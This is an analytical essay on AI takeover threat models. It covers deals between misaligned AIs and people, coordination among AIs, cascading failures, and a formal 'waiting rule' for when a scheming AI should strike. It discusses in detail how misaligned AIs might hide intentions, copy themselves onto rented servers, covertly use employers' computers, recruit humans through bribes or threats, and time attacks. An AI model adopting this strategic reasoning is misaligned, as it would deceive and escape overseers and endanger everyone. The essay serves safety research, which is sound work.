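Barnett thinks that even if AIs could take over, they might do better by trading with people. War consumes resources that both sides could have used for something else, and the side that starts it may lose. He adds that weak humans would be easy to defeat but would also pose little threat. He therefore expects AIs to pursue their aims through compromise, trade and law. People would probably keep substantial legal rights, and perhaps much wealth, even if they became much less powerful than AIs.

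Suppose an alliance of AIs has a 90% chance of winning a war against people, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything. The AIs can expect to end up with 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of what exists today, and people with 8%. A peaceful settlement that gave the AIs 80% and people 20% would be better for both. Barnett is therefore right that both sides should prefer some bargain to war, but in this example the bargain gives the AIs most of the world, and people might not remain in control.

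The case for peace also depends on how much the AIs could gain. One reply to Barnett argued that an AI might expect to build structures that capture the energy of whole stars. The losses from a war on Earth would be small by comparison, even if rebuilding took 50 years. The commenter also thought that people would remain a threat as long as they could create new AIs with different goals, and that those with military power have often taken other people's property. If AIs had such power, the law might not restrain them for long.

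Another reply argued that AIs could compete with each other and still take control from people, just as Spain conquered the New World while squabbling with England. Barnett answered that colonial wars were between societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs would inherit human institutions. Those institutions would give them common rules for trade, though they would have less reason to follow the rules if it became safe to break them.

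Barnett considered one argument for a sudden takeover significantly stronger than the others. If misaligned AIs gain a large advantage over people, they may expect to lose it soon, because people could use AI to make rapid progress on alignment. An AI might also expect its developer to replace it with a new model whose goals it likes even less. In either case, the AI would have to act before it lost its advantage.

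People would struggle to make a peaceful offer in time, because handing over a large share of power within a few years would require big changes to government. If AIs had property rights but no vote, and came to own more than 95% of all capital, they would have good reason to fear that governments would tax it away. Barnett agreed that this was a problem, but hoped that flexible institutions could adapt. He also suggested that AIs might find it better to campaign for legal rights than to seize power, though an AI that its developer will replace next month can't easily wait for a new law.

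### How much an AI wants

An AI's choice between an alliance with other AIs and a deal with people also depends on whether it always wants more resources. In an invented example, an AI has a 5% chance of taking over the world alone, which would give it all the world's resources. With a partner, its chance is 40%, but the two would split the resources equally. It can instead accept a guaranteed 1% of all resources from people. The table shows what each option is worth to an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and to one that is fully satisfied by 1%.

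| Option | Value if more is always better | Value if 1% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a takeover alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Join the alliance | 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Accept the offer from people | 0.01 | 1 |

An AI that always wants more should join the alliance unless people offer it more than 20% of everything. An AI that would be satisfied with 1% should accept the offer from people, because joining the alliance would bring it more than it needs, but with only a 40% chance.

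These results depend on trust. If the partner might cheat and keep everything, the AI that always wants more should still prefer the alliance to acting alone, as long as it thinks the partner is more than 25% likely to share. The easily satisfied AI might doubt that people will honor their offer, and should prefer that offer to a reliable alliance only if it thinks they are more than 40% likely to honor it.

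Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. According to a summary of the paper, AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, but weaker schemers might not have any better options. Similarly, if the easily satisfied AI in the example had a 90% chance of taking over alone, it would accept the offer only if it was more than 90% sure that people would pay.

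In a discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one commenter thought the case for such deals was extremely strong because some schemers might gain little from extra resources on the scale of the universe. Nobody yet knows how common such AIs would be. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that if very little would satisfy an AI, it may be wrong for its developer to withhold what it wants, but once the developer gives it freely, the AI has less reason to do anything in return.

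### Whose promises are more credible

In a July 2025 discussion of *AI 2027*, researchers considered whether humans or AIs could make the more credible offer. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which misaligned AIs take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had written a critique arguing that people might be able to defend themselves better than the scenario suggests. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the critique with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined in.

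Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. A commenter, GideonF, did not think this was obvious, because one of three AIs might get more by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80% of everything than by joining them for a third. Ruthenis replied that people can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they can't enforce it or check that it is valid. Ruthenis expected the AI to betray people once they were no longer useful, and any tools it gave them for checking its promises to have hidden flaws.

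Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, asked why AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. If just one misaligned AI sided with people, it could expose the rest. Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals but didn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than people, widely deployed and seeking large amounts of resources. These AIs would probably find a way to communicate with each other, and people would be unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources. Once AIs were capable enough, people would probably also be unable to judge their arguments about which AIs were misaligned.

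Davidson thought communication gave AIs no advantage over people in making deals, since AIs could talk to people at least as well as to each other. He thought people might even have an advantage in credibility. People can make promises through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding, while an AI planning a coup is preparing to break the law and lie. Its partners would have reason to wonder whether it was lying to them too. Davidson compared this to revolutions in which the victors turn on each other because they have undermined the rule of law.

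Finnveden replied that AIs might not have to rely on promises, because they could try to arrange the takeover so that each would still have bargaining power afterwards. For example, one AI might control the power stations and another the factories that make spare parts for them, so that neither could cheat the other without suffering for it. Finnveden said he would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed that such an arrangement was very difficult to achieve.

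Finnveden also thought that even if people could avoid a takeover by credibly offering AIs large percentages of all future resources, it was less than 50% likely that they would do it. His reason was that there are many ways to reduce the risk that he doubted people would use. He recognised that AIs might also fail to make useful deals with each other, but his first answer was that developers would keep making them smarter until they stopped failing.

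Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals, and that people might well not be. But he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing, and that an AI with limited wants might not need a large share of the future. Finnveden agreed about AIs with limited wants, and thought some might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet". If an AI wanted more, he thought a few individuals would find it hard to grant it secure legal rights or real bargaining power without a government's help.

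They also disagreed about how useful an informer would be. Davidson thought an AI might be able to give people evidence they could easily understand, such as proof that another system had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. He accepted that conspirators might choose plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but thought having to do so would at least limit their options.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* supports Finnveden's doubts about authority. A company can't commit the resources of future generations, and a government that took the risk seriously might well object to a private firm negotiating with a dangerous AI. There might also be very little time to make a deal. If AI develops quickly, a company could go almost directly from a model it can control without paying to one that would refuse even $100 billion.

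AIs also have good reasons to doubt people's promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AIs in tests and have extensive control over what AIs see and believe. An AI offered a generous deal in return for confessing may reasonably suspect another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues for making human promises more credible, and Finnveden has proposed that companies adopt policies stating when they intend to be honest. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, one version of such a policy would attach a special tag to genuine offers. But companies would then have to give up some useful tests, because the tag would lose its credibility if they ever lied while using it.

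AIs may have trouble trusting each other. Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs either to have self-regarding preferences or to be unsure what they would value after reflection, and so unsure whether other AIs would end up with the same goals. One reader objected that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect other misaligned AIs to reach the same ones. An AI considering an alliance would still have to predict how its partner will behave after they have won, when the partner may no longer need it.

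There is little direct evidence about how AIs respond to offers. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000, but the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment suggests that offering an alternative to deception can change what a model does, but Claude didn't have to choose between people and a rival alliance.

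Completing a deal quickly reduces the need for trust, as in Alexander's $1 million offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends looking for deals of this kind, such as paying an AI for evidence of misalignment that people can check immediately. An AI that sold evidence of a plot could expose its partners before they could act. But the law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that the seller might be making a bad bargain, since a developer that learns an AI is misaligned may modify it or refuse to deploy it. To make the offer attractive, the developer would also have to make a promise about what happens to the AI afterwards, and the AI would have to believe it.

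## Whether an attempt could be dangerous without any coordination

A takeover attempt might succeed even if AI systems had different goals and never bargained with each other. One system could be so much more capable than the others that it needed no partners, one failure could set off many others, or separate attempts could continue until one worked. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system attempting a takeover.

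### One system far ahead

To take over alone, an AI system would need what researchers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome everyone else, including people helped by other AI systems. How far ahead in time it would need to be depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a developer is one year ahead of its rivals. If AI systems double in ability every year, its best system is twice as capable as theirs. If they double every month, it is about 4,000 times as capable (2^12 = 4,096).

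But rapid progress could also make a year's lead much harder to keep. If AI sped up everything equally, including how quickly rivals copied each other, a one-year lead might be as rare as a lead of many decades is today. A lone takeover is therefore most plausible if AI speeds up research much more than it speeds up the spread of new methods. That could well happen because rivals would still have to find out what the leader did and build the data centres to repeat it.

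Barnett doubts that one system would get so far ahead, partly because single actors rarely hold most of the power. He also largely agrees with Christiano, the researcher Katja Grace and the economist Robin Hanson, who have argued against a sudden leap in AI ability. If abilities grow gradually, Barnett expects a potentially long period in which AI systems do better by compromising with people and with each other.

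On the other hand, an actor doesn't always need to start with a large share of the world's resources. Hitler had almost none in 1920, but controlled much of Europe twenty years later. He did it by recruiting followers, which an AI system might also be able to do. But he also provoked an alliance that defeated him, so we can't infer from this example how large a lead would be enough.

A lone system could also try to copy itself. If people allowed advanced AI to run on only a small fraction of the world's computers, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks there would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI could break into some servers, make a few copies and pay people to rent more servers. But this plan may still depend on shared goals, because copies that each want reward for themselves are potential rivals, like copies A and B in the earlier example.

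### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AIs

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them was much more capable than a person, because there could be so many of them. He based his estimate of their number on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need.

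Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then rent more computers with money they earned and look for ways to run on less computing power, which might bring their number into the billions.

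One reader asked how a developer that had spent nearly its whole budget on training could afford to run so many copies. Karnofsky replied that the developer could probably raise as much money again once the system had proved valuable, and that computing would keep getting cheaper.

He thinks such a population could protect itself from being switched off. It could use bribes, threats or promises to recruit people, who would then rent property and servers for it. Some copies could use their employer's computers for their own plans while appearing to still work for the company. Once they had a safe base, they could develop weapons or break into the systems that control existing ones.

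All of this requires the copies to act together, which Karnofsky explicitly assumes. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether those systems would win. He leaves open whether AIs would coordinate in the first place.

If the AI systems had no common purpose, having so many of them would mostly help people detect misbehaviour, as with the thousand independent systems in the opening example. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble, but doesn't think they would make the world stop using AI.

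One critic thought a general revolt was somewhat unlikely, because companies would use other AIs to oversee the ones they ran, and AIs with different owners might not be able to inspect each other's workings. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take effective alignment methods for granted, and that his argument was only about what would happen if AIs did turn against humanity.

The critic answered that AIs would still have to want to coordinate, be willing to do so and be able to, and that anything that made it easier for AIs to trust each other would tend to help people oversee them. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs could email each other, and the critic asked whether a person couldn't then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans.

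Replying to similar objections from other readers, Karnofsky said it was unclear whether AIs would share many goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. But he thought each was at least reasonably likely if developers trained them all in very similar ways. He also said he would feel "extremely nervous" if the main protection against AIs that each wanted to defeat humanity was that their different goals would keep them from cooperating.

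That is a good reason not to rely on their disunity. But if the AIs' power comes from their numbers, they need a shared goal or an alliance, so Karnofsky's argument doesn't show that AIs would be dangerous without coordination. As the last two sections explained, similar training doesn't guarantee that they will have either one.

Even if the AIs shared a goal, events might be less orderly than Karnofsky's figures suggest. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively concludes that his picture of hundreds of millions of AIs doing research and then turning on their employer leaves out geopolitics and how messy events would probably be. For example, a government that feared a rival's AI program might attack the rival's data centres long before the AIs inside were ready to revolt.

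### When one failure sets off others

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how many AI systems could fail together without planning to. In his account, training rewards systems for doing well at a task. A system that mainly sought influence would also try to do well, because that is a good way to be given more to do. Like Alexander's cake-making AI, it would behave well as long as that served its goal. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

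At first these systems would make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being shut down. Christiano thinks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Meanwhile, they would come to depend on AI for so much that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. An AI system would then have less reason to behave well, because it could gain more from being in a strong position after a catastrophe than from continuing to please its owners.

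Christiano thinks the catastrophe would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would malfunction in the unfamiliar conditions, which would make conditions even stranger and cause more systems to fail. Frightened people would also make mistakes. Afterwards, many powerful systems would be seeking influence, and people would probably be unable to get rid of them.

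Suppose ten AI systems each run part of a country's infrastructure, and the first goes out of control because of a fault. The second will seize the part it runs if it sees one other system out of control, the third if it sees two, and so on up to the tenth, which needs to see nine. The first fault then leads to the loss of all ten systems, even if they have never exchanged a message and share only a willingness to exploit disorder. But if the second system also waited until two others were out of control, the first would fail alone and engineers could repair it.

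Making the systems more alike could either prevent a cascade or make it worse. If each of the ten revolted only after five others had failed, a shock that disabled four or fewer would spread no further, but one that disabled five would cause the other five to revolt. People might therefore see years of contained minor faults and learn very little about how close they were to a major one.

Similar systems can also fail together without reacting to each other. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that a single unusual input can cause all the agents in a group of similar agents to fail simultaneously. Because the agents all confidently reach the same conclusion, people may think that several checks have confirmed the work. For example, a hundred AI inspectors that misread the same kind of sensor could all approve an unsafe power station.

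Whether a cascade counts as a takeover attempt depends on what the systems are trying to do. A program that shuts down a power grid because it misread the data isn't trying to take control, even if a hundred other programs make the same mistake. A law enforcement system that notices the courts have stopped working and locks out its commanders to stay in charge is making an attempt. Christiano's cascade could include both kinds of system, and he says it might be hard to tell from other breakdowns or from a conflict while it was happening. An attempt would become easier to recognize when people tried to regain control, because a system that was only broken wouldn't deliberately resist repair.

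The AI researcher Richard Ngo was not convinced that the systems would want a catastrophe. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police each other and make disasters less likely. He compared them to the world's leaders. People might be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at the same time, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely unless the leaders have some strong way to coordinate.

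The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that failures like this could happen without especially strong coordination. During China's warlord era in the early twentieth century, many military commanders seized power as central authority broke down. Dai thought that today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, don't do the same mainly because they would gain little from it. An AI system might gain a great deal, either by taking human property during the disorder or because desperate people gave it more power to deal with the crisis. It might also expect people to take back the influence it already had if it did nothing.

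Ngo still thought it mattered whether the systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could coordinate to cause one while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system was about as powerful as a company is now, but fairly easy if each was as powerful as a country. Dai's example makes a cascade without a shared goal more believable, but the warlords also spent years fighting each other. AI systems that fought each other might do terrible damage and still give people a chance to regain control. Systems that shared a goal or could cooperate well could pool their resources, so each would need less power for the group to win.

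### Separate attempts, repeated

Even if one failure never set off another, AI systems might continue to make separate attempts until one succeeded. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success (p), for example, then 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. The systems don't have to know about each other or want the same thing. On average, (1 − p)/p attempts fail before the first success, or 19 in this example.

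People wouldn't always get that much warning. The first attempt has a 5% chance of working, and there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the first three works. But weaker systems would give more warning. If a lone system had only a one-in-a-million chance, it would take about a million attempts to bring the overall risk to 63%, and on average almost a million failures would come before the first success. So if a takeover requires a thousand systems working together, attempts by single systems are much more useful as warnings than they are dangerous.

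The calculation so far assumes that people learn nothing from the failures. The table shows the probability that at least one attempt succeeds if p starts at 5% and people improve their defences after each failure.

| Effect of each failure on p | Over 20 attempts | Over any number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 64% | Approaches 100% |
| Falls by a tenth | 36% | 40% |
| Falls by half | 9.7% | 9.7% |

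If every failure leads people to halve the risk of the next attempt, the total risk stays just under 10% no matter how many attempts there are. More than half of that risk comes from the first attempt, before there are any failures to learn from. Even a much slower response would help, but people would still have a 40% chance of eventually losing.

The defences would also have to improve faster than the AI systems. If people halved p after each failure but the next system was twice as likely to succeed, p would stay at 5% and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would again be 64%. A failed attempt could make the next one easier by damaging infrastructure or leaving people less willing to trust their government. People might also correct only the fault they had seen. A bank that caught an AI stealing from one kind of account could protect those accounts and still give the AI's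 successor access to the others.

The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose they all rely on the same security flaw, which has a 5% chance of existing and guarantees success if it does. The total risk is then 5%, even after 20 attempts. But if the flaw exists, the first attempt succeeds without warning, and if it doesn't, people may see many failed attempts that had no chance of working. Independent attempts are more likely to include a success, but they also give people more opportunities to prevent it.

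The number of attempts depends on whether an AI system would accept a 5% chance of success or wait for a better one. Either way, failed attempts would make people safer only if people noticed and responded.

### Losing control without a takeover attempt

*What failure looks like* also describes a slower failure in which no system has to try to seize power. Christiano observes that machine learning works best for goals that people can measure over short periods. It's easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true. As AI gets better at these measurable goals, it could make complaining to the police harder, or surround investors with advisers who convince them that their money is doing good.

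People would correct some of these problems by choosing better measures and banning obvious abuses. Christiano thinks the task would eventually become too complicated for them and they would need AI to help, which would lead to the same trouble with measurement. Countries that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would become richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

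A gradual loss of control differs from a cascade, which would involve obvious destruction. But in the discussion of Christiano's essay, Shulman argued that its language could mislead readers into thinking that AI systems would never take control by force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow the gradual loss of control, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to avoid disaster. Shulman doubted that the world would remain partly under human control for long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose almost everything.

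The AI researcher Andrew Critch develops a similar idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that there are several centres of power. In his main story, companies adopt AI software that can manage their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so more of them do, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, and it becomes hard to argue in court that they do harm. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

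Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate instead of being replaced. The outcome is the same each time because competition still favours faster production, whoever takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin the group. He adds that persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

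He therefore doubts that correcting or shutting down individual AI systems would be enough. People would also have to reduce the pressure to compete, for example through rules that apply to every company. But someone asked in reply why a company with well-aligned AI would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, since it could automate and trade just as efficiently as the others. The objection is strong if shareholders want to protect the drinking water and can tell what their company is doing. It's weaker if they own only a few of the companies, or if each company would lose business by being the first to hold back.

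In a faster version of Critch's story, the AI-run organisations do make something like a bid for power. Armed drones visit some national leaders and encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons, and three of the organisations agree to divide the Earth between them to avoid a conflict. By then the organisations are using threats and have made a bargain, so this version isn't an example of danger without coordination.

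In another of his stories, nobody tries to take power. Two countries set up automatic systems to retaliate with overwhelming force if they detect an attack, and one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Investigators who searched both systems before the war for a hidden takeover plan would have found nothing, because each was doing what its government had built it to do.

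## When a misaligned system would act and when it would wait

A misaligned AI system with a 5% chance of taking over the world could try straight away or wait for better odds. If it tries now, people will probably see it fail and can learn from the attempt, but if it waits, they may see nothing until it has become much more dangerous. Its best choice depends on what is likely to happen to it while it waits and on how much it cares who ends up in control.

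### A rule for waiting

Suppose a system can attempt a takeover now with probability p₀ of success, or wait until that probability rises to p₁. While it waits, there is a probability h that its developer replaces it with a new model. The new model would succeed in taking over with probability q, and the old system values that outcome s times as much as its own success, where s ranges from 0, if it places no value on the new model's success, to 1, if it values both equally and so shares a goal with the new model.

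Let the system's own takeover be worth 1 to it, and any outcome in which people stay in control be worth 0. Acting now is then worth p₀, and the system should wait if

(1 − h)p₁ + h·s·q > p₀.

The first term is the value of surviving and trying later, and the second is the value of leaving the job to a successor.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of succeeding if it acts now and an 80% chance if it waits until it is ready, but the developer is 90% likely to replace it before then. Its successor would also have an 80% chance. If s is 0, waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. That is less than 0.10, so the system should act now, even though it will probably fail. If s is 1, waiting is worth 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.80, so the system should wait.

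A system does better to wait once s reaches about 0.03, meaning that it cares about a thirtieth as much about its successor's victory as about its own. The same is true of a system that sees a one-in-thirty chance that its successor has exactly the same goal, and would place no value on its victory otherwise. So even a slight overlap in goals between one generation and the next can be enough to make waiting the better choice.

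That result depends on the system having poor odds now. If the other numbers stay the same, the overlap it needs rises quickly as its current odds improve.

| Chance of success now | Smallest s at which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.86 |

A slight overlap of goals would therefore prevent attempts with a 10% chance of success but not those with a 50% chance. Nine out of ten of the prevented attempts would have failed and served as warnings. People would see fewer attempts, and those attempts would be more likely to succeed.

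Even a completely selfish system wouldn't always act at once. With s at 0, the system in the example should wait if the chance of replacement is below 87.5%. A selfish system has more reason to hurry if developers replace models every few months than if they keep the same model in service for years.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for rivals, meaning systems with other goals that might take over first. If there is a 50% chance that a rival wins in the meantime, waiting is worth half as much, and the goal overlap needed to justify waiting in the example rises from 0.03 to 0.17. If the chance is above 87.5%, the system should act now even if its successor fully shares its goal.

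The pseudonymous writer titotal, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, has modeled this race. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs are single-minded and that each one threatens all the others. An AI's chance of final victory is then its chance of defeating people divided by the number of AIs in the contest. Suppose its chance of defeating people starts at 1% and doubles every year. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, its overall chance rises from 1% to about 1.3% after a year, so it should wait. If the number triples each year, its overall chance falls to about 0.7%, so it should attack immediately.

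In this model, an AI that knows it is improving more slowly than its competitors should therefore try even a million-to-one plan, because its chances will only get worse. If most AIs were like this, titotal expects a continuous stream of doomed attacks. An AI might also prefer a quick plan with a 50% chance of beating people to a slow plan that was certain to beat them.

He counts new versions of the same software among the rivals. In his example, developers adjust a model whose goal is blue paperclips so that the next version's goal is red ones. The old version gets nothing if the new one wins, so it has to act first. This is the case where s is 0 in the waiting rule. If the old version placed even a little value on red paperclips, and not too many other AIs were competing with it, it might do better to let its successor win.

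The rule also assumes that a failed attempt ruins the successor's chances. If people ignored the failure and the successor still had an 80% chance, a system that shared its successor's goal would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 from trying now and 0.80 from waiting, so trying would be slightly better. But if people's reaction cut the successor's chance from 80% to 40%, trying would be worth only 0.46. Even a cut to 77% would make waiting better. An AI with a shared goal therefore holds back when it expects people to react, and the better people are at learning from failed attempts, the fewer attempts such AIs will make.

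Whether a system waits also depends on how much it values later success. A system that cares only about the next few weeks has no reason to prepare for something that will take years. But a system doesn't have to be very far-sighted for waiting to make sense. When s is 1, the system in the example should wait if it values a later success more than an eighth as much as an immediate one.

A system has to act on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. If the 10% figure is correct, a selfish system might attack and fail even though it estimated its chances accurately. A system that shared its successor's goal would attack only if it put its chance above 80%, eight times too high, so failed attempts by such systems mostly require a serious mistake.

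### Barak and Greenblatt

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. Barak mainly objects that they see sharp divisions where reality is continuous. They separate the period before AI systems can kill everyone from the period after, and doubt that lessons from the first will hold in the second. Barak expects AI systems to improve gradually, and people's defences to improve with them because people will also use AI. He therefore expects many accidents and harmful outcomes long before any AI system could destroy humanity.

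Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because at some point a failure would kill the people who could have learned from it. Methods tested only before that point would still have to work after it.

They discussed this through the example of Bob, a colleague whom people test as the mock dictator of their town and then appoint as the real dictator of their country. Barak answered that there would be many generations of Bobs. The early ones would do an intern's work, and later ones would manage teams of other Bobs, then perhaps run a town and a province. For the final betrayal to be a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else. He thought this was logically possible but highly unlikely.

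Small risks of discovery add up here, as they do for the thousand independent systems in the opening example. A scheming model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving itself away on each task would probably do so within a million tasks, and a popular model would reach that number very quickly. But somebody also has to notice the slip and understand it, and Barak accepted that people might explain away one failure after another. In that case, he wrote, humanity would have had many shots, not just one, and missed them all.

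One commenter agreed that a warning might come from an AI that had only a 10% chance of taking over but tried anyway, because it expected more powerful AIs to arrive and thought this was its best opportunity. This is the waiting rule with a small s. The commenter still thought that an AI with a 95% chance would be in a very different position from any that people had tested, because turning against them would be a good plan only then. Another commenter compared the change to a football team going from training to a match. Barak replied that there is no single match day, since companies already use AI models for real work and keep giving them more of it.

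He also doubted that any model would wait for its successors before acting. He argued that such a model would have to care only about taking over the world and also identify with models that didn't exist yet. He expected the tendency to act covertly to grow or shrink gradually from one generation to the next, so people could observe it well before AI became superhuman.

Ryan Greenblatt then asked whether Barak would change his mind if all scheming AIs were perfectly allied, so that each was willing to let a later one take over instead. In the rule's terms, Greenblatt was asking about an s of 1, while Barak had in mind an s close to 0. A model could also wait at values in between. With a 10% chance of success, it wouldn't have to identify strongly with its successor, as long as it gained something from the successor's victory, so Barak seems to set too strict a condition for waiting.

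His other argument holds up better. He pointed out that an AI can do many bad things short of taking over the world, and that people who expect no warning tend to assume that only a takeover is worth anything to it. Suppose a takeover is worth 1 to an AI, and it can steal something worth g. It has a 1% chance of getting caught, in which case it would lose everything it hopes to gain by waiting. If waiting is worth 0.80, it should steal whenever g is more than 0.008. For an AI that always wants more resources, no bank account is worth that much. But an AI that would be content with a few million dollars should steal them now, because they are worth almost as much to it as the whole world. So a population of AIs with varied wants would probably produce some early thefts, even if the most ambitious ones behaved perfectly.

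Greenblatt broadly agreed that researchers would be able to study scheming in advance, but he thought this could easily go badly. He asked Barak to imagine that all schemers above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide, and that AIs can take over together only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only schemers below X and would have to hope their methods still worked at Y.

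The schemers below X might also be misleading, because those that are bad at hiding may differ in important ways from those that are good at it. Those just below X would be more similar to the dangerous ones, but people would often fail to detect them. Suppose researchers find signs of scheming in 30 out of 100 test versions of a model. They change the training, and the signs disappear. Either the new training has removed the scheming or it has made the model slightly better at hiding it. Both would produce the same result, so the test shouldn't change how likely the researchers think each explanation is.

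The time between AI becoming able to hide its misalignment and becoming able to take over matters a great deal. Barak cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which suggested in 2025 that the length of task AI could complete was roughly quadrupling every year. At that rate, if takeover required 64 times the ability needed to hide, measured by task length, the gap would last three years. Barak saw such gaps as a reason for optimism because people would have time to learn. Greenblatt worried that AI might speed up its own development so much that people would be extremely rushed. If ability quadrupled every month, the same gap would last three months.

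Greenblatt also warned that researchers might have few distinct AI systems to study, since capable ones are expensive to make. One of his suggestions was to create schemers whose goals are not allied, because they would be more likely to take risks or accept deals. The waiting rule supports this suggestion, but studying an AI that takes risks because it has no allies may reveal little about one that has many.

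Barak replied that scheming and collusion were among the harder things to study, but that he still expected useful results from current and upcoming models. He added that those results might show that the problems were getting worse and had no good solutions yet. He also accepted that if AI models ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could cause human extinction. Both men expected weaker systems to provide some evidence, and they disagreed mainly about how much of it would apply to stronger ones.

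### A thousand plotters who guess

The discussion so far has assumed that AIs know their chances of success, but titotal thinks they often won't. To predict whether a takeover will succeed, an AI has to predict how billions of people will respond and whether weapons it has never tested will work, and it can't run many experiments without exposing itself. He thinks the likely result is that an AI attacks too early and fails. He calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a video game player who charges into battle while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

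He tests the idea with a simple simulation in which a thousand AIs are secretly and independently plotting to take over the world. An AI needs ten years of preparation to have an 80% chance of victory, but each AI has to guess how long it needs. The guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between 8 and 12 years. Each AI attacks after preparing for as long as it guessed it needed.

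In titotal's runs, most of the AIs have a reasonable idea of what they need, but the most overconfident one attacks first, most often at about 3.8 years. The first attacker does not wait nearly long enough in any of the runs.

The first attack comes later when there are fewer plotters. With ten, it most often comes at about 7.5 years, which is still too early. Each plotter has an even chance of guessing too low, so the probability that none of n independent plotters attacks too early is 0.5ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten plotters and one in eight for three.

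titotal also considers AIs that arrive one after another. In this version, companies release new models over five years, during which the preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one and its guesses become more accurate. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The early models were the worst judges, and they also had a head start.

He found one case in which the plotters did well. He spread the releases over 50 years and made takeover so difficult at first that it required a century of preparation. Even the most overconfident early models planned to prepare for decades, and before they acted, much better models arrived and struck on time. When he reduced the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. Early failures are therefore less likely if AI improves quickly and the early models are only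 slightly overconfident.

One objection is that a cautious AI might wait until it was almost certain of victory, so that even a large mistake would leave it with good odds. titotal replies that one less cautious AI among many would be enough for an early attack. He also thinks that one failed attack could set off others, because the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown. A series of attacks would make the danger much easier to recognise, but could also do far more damage than a lone attack.

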